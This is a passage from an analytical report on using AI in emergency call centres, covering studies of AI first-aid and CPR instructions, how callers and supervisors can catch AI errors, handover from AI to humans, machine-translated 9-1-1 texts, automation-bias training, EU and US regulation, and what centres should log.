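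Callers can notice some errors without medical knowledge. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test in which a researcher, Birkun, asked an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot to guide a bystander who was unsure whether the victim was breathing. In 5 of 10 attempts, the chatbot did not ask for the address, which any caller could realise an ambulance needs. But participant 15 in the bleeding simulation did not point out the same omission, so callers may not mention an error even when they are able to notice it.

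So the second premise is reasonable for medical steps but much weaker for facts about the scene. An AI that invites callers to reassess "anything" encourages them to doubt the steps they are least able to judge.

### How good the instructions are

The strongest evidence that an AI can give good instructions comes from ChatCPR, an open-source AI that coaches people through CPR. Desai, Ayers and colleagues published the study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, they first tested general-purpose models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, in simulated emergencies. The patients ranged from toddlers to older people, and the scenarios included drowning and collapsing while jogging.

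The researchers scored the models against two checklists. The basic one covered essentials such as where to press and how fast. The advanced one added steps that improve the chance of survival, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The models' average scores ranged from 79% (Gemini) to 97% (Grok and Claude) on the basic steps, and from 61% (Llama) to 75% (ChatGPT) on the advanced steps.

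The team then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training materials and CPR guidance, and revised it repeatedly to correct the failures they had seen. They compared its instructions with dispatchers' instructions from 12 real 9-1-1 calls. The evaluators did not know which instructions came from the AI.

| | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, simulated emergencies | 90% | 70% |
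| ChatCPR, the same simulated emergencies | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers, 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, the same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

The researchers had used the simulations to improve ChatCPR, so its perfect score on them is not surprising. The real calls are a better test because they were a separate set. Its advantage on the real calls was largest for steps such as checking whether the patient was responsive, explaining how deep and fast to press, and telling the caller to fetch a defibrillator. It missed only one item, in one call, by asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order.

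These scores measure only the instructions. The callers in the recordings were talking to human dispatchers, so no one gave chest compressions on ChatCPR's instructions. An AI could mention every item on the checklist and still confuse a caller, or take so long that compressions start late. In the bleeding simulation, at least 12 people failed even though the AI told them to use a cloth, apply pressure and maintain it.

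*Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* describes a Spanish study whose method could test this. Callers phoned the emergency number about a mannequin that recorded the rate, depth and recoil of their compressions, and the dispatchers did not know the calls were simulated. Researchers could randomly assign such callers to ChatCPR or a dispatcher, then compare what the callers did.

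Twelve calls are also too few to detect rare but dangerous errors. An AI that makes no such errors in 12 calls could still make them in up to 22% of all calls (the upper 95% confidence limit). Ayers writes that real-world trials are essential, and his team intends ChatCPR to support dispatchers, not replace them.

A much weaker system shows why "follow the AI" cannot be a general rule. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, built a first-aid assistant that runs offline on a phone, for use after an earthquake or in a remote place. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on about 4,400 first-aid questions and answers, and tested it on 41 new questions. Four large language models scored the answers from 0 to 5 against Australian and New Zealand guidelines. A score of 5 meant a layperson could follow the answer without help, and an answer containing a dangerous instruction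 could score at most 1.

The best of seven versions of the assistant averaged 2.51 overall and 2.16 on questions about life-threatening situations. No judge gave any of its answers a 5, and 13.4% of its ratings were 0 or 1. A medical professional gave ten of its answers a similar average of 2.40. Some low scores may reflect the choice of guidelines. For example, the scoring treated abdominal thrusts for choking as dangerous, although guidelines in other countries recommend them for adults. The researchers conclude that the assistant is not ready for emergency use.

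One question concerned a forearm that was still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. The correct next step was a tourniquet, but a version of the AI without access to reference examples advised another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure. A novice could easily find that advice sensible, but someone trained in bleeding control would probably recognise the error.

HandsOnAid and ChatCPR did different tasks and were scored on different scales. But both could sound equally calm on the phone, and a caller would have no way to know which kind of AI she was talking to. Whether the third premise is true depends on the system, so the centre has to check it before the AI takes any calls.

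### Reluctant callers

People often hesitate to start CPR. They may fear hurting the patient, feel disgusted or believe the patient is already dead. Call takers are trained to overcome this hesitation, not to reopen the medical decision because of it. Many centres teach "repetitive persistence", in which the call taker repeats a request in the same calm words and adds a reason until the caller responds.

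This seems to conflict with the earlier advice that an AI should find out why a caller has refused before it repeats itself, but the two methods suit different callers. A screaming caller may not have taken in the instruction, so repeating it gives him another chance to hear it. Repetition won't help a caller who has understood the instruction but says her father is too heavy to lift.

How the call taker introduces CPR also matters. Riou and colleagues (2018) studied calls about cardiac arrests in Perth, Australia. Callers agreed to do CPR much more often when told "we're going to do CPR" than when asked "do you want to do CPR?" The study did not randomize the wording, and some call takers may have asked because the caller already sounded unwilling. Agreement also doesn't show that callers did good compressions. Still, the result suggests that an AI should not present urgent treatment as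 a choice.

Experiments on clearer instructions also support this. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* reports a randomised simulation with university students who had no medical training. Simple instructions combined with encouragement were associated with faster and more accurate recognition of cardiac arrest and earlier compressions, without reducing the overall quality of CPR. Because the script changed several things at once, the study cannot separate the effect of encouragement from that of shorter sentences. The Red Cross guideline review *dispatcher telecommunicator assisted cpr* also links simpler wording to better CPR.

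The fourth premise therefore has good support where the caller must start something frightening. A good call taker still asks many questions about the patient to decide what to do, but doesn't ask the caller to judge whether chest compressions are a good idea.

### Did more commands lead to better first aid?

One result from the ChatGPT simulation seems to support having the AI give commands. Grace and colleagues found that participants gave better first aid when a larger share of the AI's turns contained a command (r = 0.516, p = 0.010). The AI gave commands in 81% of its turns with the five successful participants and in 72% with the other 20. The researchers suggest that repeated instruction may have helped or motivated people to control the bleeding.

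The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 25 sessions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.76, so the link could be weak or very strong. The researchers also measured about 20 features of the conversations and looked for links with first aid, trust, workload and self-efficacy. Of these roughly 80 comparisons, about four would reach the usual level of significance by chance, and the paper reports no correction for this. The reported correlation may also be one of the copying mistakes noted earlier.

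Even if the correlation is accurate, it does not show that commands caused the better performance. A participant who described the wound clearly and got to work may have given the AI more reason to issue commands. Better first aid also correlated with more turns in which the AI made a statement (r = 0.426), so explanations or feedback could have helped as much as commands.

The measure is weak evidence of how directive an AI should be, because the researchers counted any turn with an imperative sentence. "Stay calm" counted as much as "Press harder", and so did "Check whether blood is coming through the cloth", which asks the caller to look for evidence that the treatment is failing. Participants also asked more questions in sessions with more commands. If that result is correct, it is evidence against the fear that a directive AI silences people.

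Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning callers to one of two versions of the same AI, which would give identical medical content either as orders or as advice. They would also need to plant a few errors that callers could notice, because a study in which the AI was always right would make obedience look best.

### When a check pays

The four premises involve probabilities and costs, so a simple rule can bring them together. Suppose the AI invites the caller to consider whether an instruction is right before she acts on it. On average, this check does more good than harm if:

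e·d·L > (1 − e)·r·M + c

- e is the chance that the instruction is wrong.
- d is the chance that the caller catches a wrong instruction.
- L is the loss she avoids by catching it.
- r is the chance that she rejects a right instruction.
- M is the loss from rejecting it.
- c is the cost of the delay.

The left side is the expected gain from checking. A check prevents loss only if the instruction is wrong and the caller catches the error. The right side is the expected loss from rejecting good instructions plus the harm from the delay, which occurs whether the instruction is right or wrong.

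The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Let the AI be wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1) and let both kinds of mistake cost 10 units (L = M = 10). A novice catches 30% of wrong instructions (d = 0.3) and rejects 5% of right ones (r = 0.05):

gain = 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.30

loss = 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, plus c

She loses by checking even if it takes no time. A trained person catches 80% of wrong instructions (d = 0.8) and rejects only 2% of right ones (r = 0.02):

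gain = 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.80

loss = 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18, plus c

The trained person gains if c is below 0.62. If c is in percentage points of survival and each minute of delay lowers survival by about one point, this threshold is a delay of about 37 seconds.

Ten points may be too high an estimate of the average loss from failing to give CPR. Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, studied 80,784 patients in a Korean registry and estimated that bystander CPR raised the share who survived with good brain function by 5.2 percentage points. That figure is uncertain because the registry did not record whether bystanders gave CPR for 70% of otherwise eligible cases. Halving both losses would halve the time the trained person can spend checking before it does more harm than good, to about 19 seconds, but checking would still do more harm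 than good for the novice.

The result also depends on the AI's accuracy. With these values of d and r, the novice gains from an instant check only when more than one instruction in seven is wrong. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* reports that an older Bing chatbot gave incorrect first-aid advice for heart attacks in 25% to 45% of its answers, well above that level. If only one instruction in 100 were wrong, even the trained person would lose by checking, because the gain would be 0.08 and the loss about 0.20. A centre that installs a better AI may therefore need to ask callers to make fewer checks.

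Whether stopping to question helps or does harm can depend on the stakes. In every row of the table, the AI is wrong one time in ten, and L, M, d and r keep their earlier values unless the first column gives a different one.

| Illustrative case | Gain | Loss before delay | Check pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ordinary instruction | 0.30 | 0.45 | Never |
| Trained person, ordinary instruction | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
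| Trained person, starting compressions (L = 1) | 0.08 | 0.18 | Never |
| Novice, moving someone with a possible neck injury (L = 30, M = 2) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Novice, confirming the address (d = 0.95, r = 0.01) | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

Even a trained person should start chest compressions without debate, because withholding them from someone in cardiac arrest can kill him, while giving them to someone whose heart is beating can hurt and may crack a rib but seldom does serious damage. Moving someone with a neck injury can paralyse him, and waiting another minute usually does little harm, so even a novice should stop and think first.

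The rule assumes that a caller who catches an error will then do the right thing, which she may not know how to do. It also treats each instruction separately, although a caller who has just doubted one step may be slower to take the next. Finally, it treats d and r as fixed, but a verification prompt about something visible can raise d, and an AI that answers an objection well can lower r.

### Checking without stopping

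The quickest check is one that the caller can make while she keeps working. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* recommends that centres carry out the steps of a call in parallel where possible, so that compressions start sooner. Once treatment is under way, an AI can apply the same idea by saying "Keep pushing. Has he moved?", which takes almost no time, instead of "Stop and see if he's all right", which interrupts the compressions. Since the novice in the example loses even when c is zero, the AI should ask her what she sees, not whether she agrees with the treatment.

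Pauses make sense before steps that can injure the patient. Salvi and colleagues' list of dangerous instructions, a useful starting point, includes removing an object stuck in a wound, taking off a tourniquet, giving food or water to someone who is unconscious, and moving a person with a suspected spinal injury without the proper technique. Before a rescuer moves a patient who has fallen, for example, the AI could say "Don't move him yet" and ask how he fell. It should skip the pause if staying put is more dangerous, as in a fire.

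A novice caller can't tell whether a compression rate or a drug dose is correct, so developers have to test such instructions before the AI takes calls, and software has to check them during the call. Having the AI review its own answers may not be enough. Salvi and colleagues added a step in which their small model labelled each of its answers safe or unsafe and replaced the unsafe ones with a general message. The average score hardly changed (2.32 with the step and 2.34 without it). The general message could replace a dangerous answer, but it didn't include the instructions the caller needed.

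A human supervisor can catch errors that neither the caller nor the AI notices, especially with video. In *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* (Acosta, 2025), an AI talked three volunteers without medical training through examinations of ten simulated stroke patients while a phone filmed the important parts. A physician who reviewed the AI's reports and the videos identified the correct diagnosis every time. But the physician found incorrect scores and false information in the reports, and felt confident enough to make preliminary treatment decisions in only 40% of cases. The physician reviewed finished reports, so the study does not show whether a supervisor could spot such errors quickly enough to correct an instruction during a call.

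## Training, supervision and law in emergency call centres

### Why an override button is not enough

To protect the patient, a supervisor has to correct an AI's wrong instruction while the caller is still acting on it. If she reads the AI's report after the call, she can only correct the record. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

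Suppose an AI call taker asks a woman whether her father is breathing, and she answers, "Sort of, he's snoring." He is actually gasping, but the AI tells her to roll him on his side. The supervisor's screen shows "Breathing: yes" and a button for taking over the call, but nothing that gives the supervisor a reason to press it. To check the AI's conclusion, the supervisor needs to see the daughter's words or, better, hear the gasps.

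The supervisor also needs practice, because she may no longer recognise gasping quickly if the AI has been taking most of the medical calls. She also needs the authority to take over a call when she has doubts. If her manager asks her to justify every takeover but never asks about the calls she left to the AI, she may wait until she is certain before she takes over.

Time is harder to provide than it seems. Suppose that at any moment each call the AI is handling has a 5% chance of needing a human, independently of the others, and that a supervisor can take over only one. If she watches 8 calls, the chance that at least two need her at once is:

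1 − 0.95⁸ − (8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷) ≈ 6%

If she watches 20 calls, it is about 26%. The risk would be higher in a storm, when many calls can go wrong together.

Article 14 also requires that the system can halt "in a safe state". On an emergency line, the AI can stop safely only when a human is ready to speak to the caller, because a caller whose AI stops during chest compressions loses her only help.

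### Taking over a call from the AI

Ramos suggests that dispatchers could become supervisors who step into complex or high-risk calls while AI manages routine ones. People who step in often start at a disadvantage, known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from working actively to watching passively.

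Situational awareness includes noticing the facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen. A supervisor can read the facts of a call in a transcript within seconds. But the transcript may not show that the father's gasps are getting further apart, so she may not realise what the word "snoring" means or what is about to happen.

Hospitals have a similar problem when one doctor hands patients over to another. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a structured handover programme called I-PASS in nine hospitals and found that medical errors fell by 23% after it began. The study only compared errors before and after, so other changes may have contributed. In I-PASS, the outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and warns of what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. An emergency call allows only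 seconds for this, but an AI could follow a shorter version.

A human may take over the call from the AI when the caller asks for one, the caller and the AI cannot settle an objection, or the supervisor hears something wrong. The centre can also set fixed triggers, such as any doubt about the patient's breathing. The AI's low confidence should not be the only trigger, because the AI can be confidently wrong.

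The AI then gives the supervisor a summary. Here are two invented summaries of the same call.

| Conclusions only | Conclusions with evidence |
|---|---|
| Man, 60s, unconscious, breathing. Told caller to put him on his side. Ambulance on its way. | Man, 60s, not waking. Daughter says he is "sort of snoring"; AI took this as breathing. Told her to roll him on his side; she has not done so yet. Ambulance on its way to 14 Oak Street; she has given the address only once. |

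The shorter summary presents the AI's mistake as fact. With the longer one, the supervisor can spot the mistake and she also learns what the daughter is doing now.

During the transfer, the AI should keep coaching until the supervisor speaks, then stop at once so that the caller does not hear two sets of instructions. The supervisor can listen in while she reads the summary, so that she hears background sound the summary leaves out. She should not put the caller on hold.

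Finally, the supervisor tells the caller that a person has taken over and confirms the facts the next instruction depends on. Asking "How often does his chest rise?" takes a few seconds and could reveal the AI's error. Repeating every question would waste time and might make the caller think nobody had been listening. If the caller is already giving compressions, she should continue while she answers.

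### Translated texts to 9-1-1

A human can take over only if someone notices that the AI has made a mistake. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a 9-1-1 centre in Ohio where mistakes were very hard to notice. The centre, which serves a city of 900,000 people, had begun using software that automatically translated text messages in 55 languages.

The software company had given the centre's staff no evaluation data or quality assurance. Nobody was measuring whether the tool achieved its aim of faster responses for people with limited English, and no human translator checked the messages, live or afterwards.

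Two of the researchers visited in September 2025 with speakers of Arabic and Nepali, who tried the tool in their own languages. The tool was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the Nepali tester was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. This was a brief trial of a new service, so it does not show how often the translations were wrong.

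Neither the call taker nor the person texting had a good way to judge how much to trust the tool. The call taker saw the original message beside the translation but usually could not read it. She might have noticed a garbled translation, but a fluent mistranslation would have looked the same to her as a correct one.

The person texting did not see the translation or the language the software had detected, and nobody told them that a machine was translating. If a reply made no sense, they might have blamed their own wording or the call taker. They also had no reason to avoid slang or abbreviations that the software might mistranslate. The centre's managers had no accuracy figures, so they could not advise texters or call takers how far to trust the tool, and anyone's trust would have matched its reliability only by chance.

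Court and colleagues recommend that both the call taker and the person texting see the translation and confirm the language. The person texting is more likely to know some English than the call taker is to know Nepali, so they could catch errors that the call taker would miss. They also recommend letting people switch to a human interpreter at any point. The city already provided interpreters for voice calls and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024.

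They acknowledge that long disclaimers could cause delay or confusion in an emergency and that researchers need to test this. A one-line notice would take less time to read, and human translators could prepare it in advance in every language the tool supports.

### Practising with an AI that fails

Staff may check an AI more carefully if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who used fault-diagnosis software to operate a simulated process plant. People who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some still checked too little.

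Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) taught some participants in a simulated flying task about automation bias. These participants followed fewer wrong prompts than the others, but they were no better at noticing problems that the automation had failed to report. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, so adding a second supervisor would not necessarily help. The research did not involve emergency calls.

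If the AI is wrong in only one exercise in 50, about two-thirds of call takers will complete 20 training exercises without seeing it make a mistake. Trainers therefore have to include more AI errors than call takers will see at work. But too many errors could teach them to reject good advice. Trainers should therefore tell them the real error rate and score them on accepting correct advice as well as catching mistakes.

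Nashville's emergency communications department has a training system that could run such exercises. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports that it grew to 190 users and 1,120 sessions over six months. AI plays the caller over ordinary telephone equipment, and trainers choose the incident and the caller's age, emotional state and command of English. Afterwards, the software checks the conversation against 1,651 protocol requirements and shows the trainee which steps they missed.

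For the assessment, the developers turned the requirements into formal rules, such as asking for the address within the first three turns, and used a language model only to answer narrow questions within each rule. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method that used a language model alone.

However, the system trains people to take calls, not to work with an AI assistant. Trainees do not have to decide whether to follow an AI's advice during a call, so the deployment does not show that the training would help them rely on AI any better. Chen and Ma also acknowledge that they have not fully measured whether the practice carries over to live calls.

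One of their findings does concern trust in AI. Trainees could report errors in the software's assessments, but in 28% of these reports the trainee had made the mistake. For example, one trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed they had asked for the address without verifying it. Quality assurance staff compared such reports with the recordings before developers changed anything, which kept the developers from weakening a correct assessment or ignoring the other 72% of reports.

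The department could teach people when to rely on AI by adding an AI assistant to the simulated calls and planting errors in some of its advice.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch or prioritise emergency services. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count software as high-risk if it listens to a call and helps the call taker recognise a life-threatening emergency. This description closely matches the Copenhagen alert. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that involving a human does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. An autonomous AI call taker that judged how urgent a call was would presumably be high-risk too.

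Under the draft, software that transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk if it does not evaluate the call. Training simulators are not high-risk either. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page exempts translating applications for public benefits because the translation is not decisive, but it gives no example for emergency calls. That reasoning would be hard to apply to the Ohio texts, because the call taker could usually read only the translation.

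Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. It does not mention the opposite mistake of disregarding correct advice. It also covers only the people assigned to oversee the system, so it gives callers no right to question the AI.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a call centre, for example, the provider does not decide how many calls each supervisor watches. Article 26 of the Act fills part of this gap by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

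Emergency centres do not have to meet these duties yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI embedded in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

Systems already in use on the start date may have longer. The European Commission notes that the rules do not apply to them unless their design changes significantly. For those that public authorities use, Digital Policy Alert lists a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030. A public emergency centre that installed an alert system in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply with the oversight rules, if the system's design did not change significantly.

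Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), organisations must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty is weaker than the one in the original AI Act, which required them to ensure that literacy.

### Law and standards in the United States

In the United States, some of the clearest legal duties concern access to the service rather than human oversight of AI. Court and colleagues list federal laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act, that require emergency services to ensure language access for people with limited English.

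Federal health regulators went further in 2024. Their rule under the Affordable Care Act directed federally funded health programmes to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical text. Whether the rule covers a given 9-1-1 centre depends partly on the centre's funding. A live text exchange also leaves little time for review.

The state of Ohio has had a detailed policy on buying and governing AI since 2023, but Court and colleagues found no equivalent for the city's departments, which include the 9-1-1 centre. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which legislators later postponed, imposed extra duties on high-risk systems, including those that influence access to essential government services.

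At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Court and colleagues note that it has no specific provisions for language access. In April 2026 NIST announced a further profile for AI in critical infrastructure, but it had not published the details when Court and colleagues were writing.

The main professional bodies are APCO International and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). Chen and Ma cite two 2015 standards from these bodies, one on minimum training for call takers and one on quality assurance. Both predate language models that could hold a conversation with a caller, so meeting them does not show that staff can catch an AI's mistakes.

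### What a centre should log

A centre that counts only how often staff override the AI can miss both blind trust and under-reliance. Suppose two centres each review 1,000 pieces of AI advice, of which 900 were right and 100 were wrong.

| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | 60 | 20 |
| Right advice rejected (of 900) | 45 | 5 |

Both centres have an override rate of 8.5%, but staff at Centre A accept three times as many errors and reject nine times as much good advice. Each centre therefore needs to log accepted errors and rejected correct advice separately. To identify blind trust, reviewers should also record whether the staff member could have noticed each accepted error.

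People rarely report errors they have not noticed, so the centre has to look for them in a random sample of calls. Chen and Ma report that manual quality assurance covers fewer than 10% of calls. If reviewers find no AI errors that call takers accepted in 300 random calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 1,000 calls a year at a centre where AI handles 100,000. Reviewers should judge the AI's advice before they learn what the call taker did or what happened to the patient, because knowing the result can bias them.

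The centre should measure the time to override from the first evidence that the AI was wrong, not from the start of the call. If the daughter mentions snoring at 40 seconds and the supervisor steps in at 70, the delay is 30 seconds. The centre should also record when the caller starts following the corrected instruction, and how long callers wait after asking for a human.

The log should show whether the call taker opened or acknowledged each alert. This would separate rejected alerts from unnoticed ones, which was not possible with the Copenhagen results. If an AI talks to callers, the centre should log corrections, objections and requests for a human, along with how the AI responded.

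Ambulance and hospital records can show what was wrong with the patient, including emergencies that neither the AI nor the call taker recognised. But a patient can die after good advice or survive bad advice, so outcomes cannot replace a review of the call. The centre should also record the software version, because an update can change how often the AI is wrong and make staff's experience with it outdated.

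Managers could also use this log to monitor staff. The European Commission's draft treats the use of AI to monitor or evaluate workers' performance as a separate high-risk use, but excludes systems that serve purely safety purposes from that category. Even where such monitoring is legal, it can distort what the centre is trying to measure. If managers discipline call takers for wrongly overriding the AI but not for accepting its errors, call takers who have doubts can best avoid discipline by following the AI.
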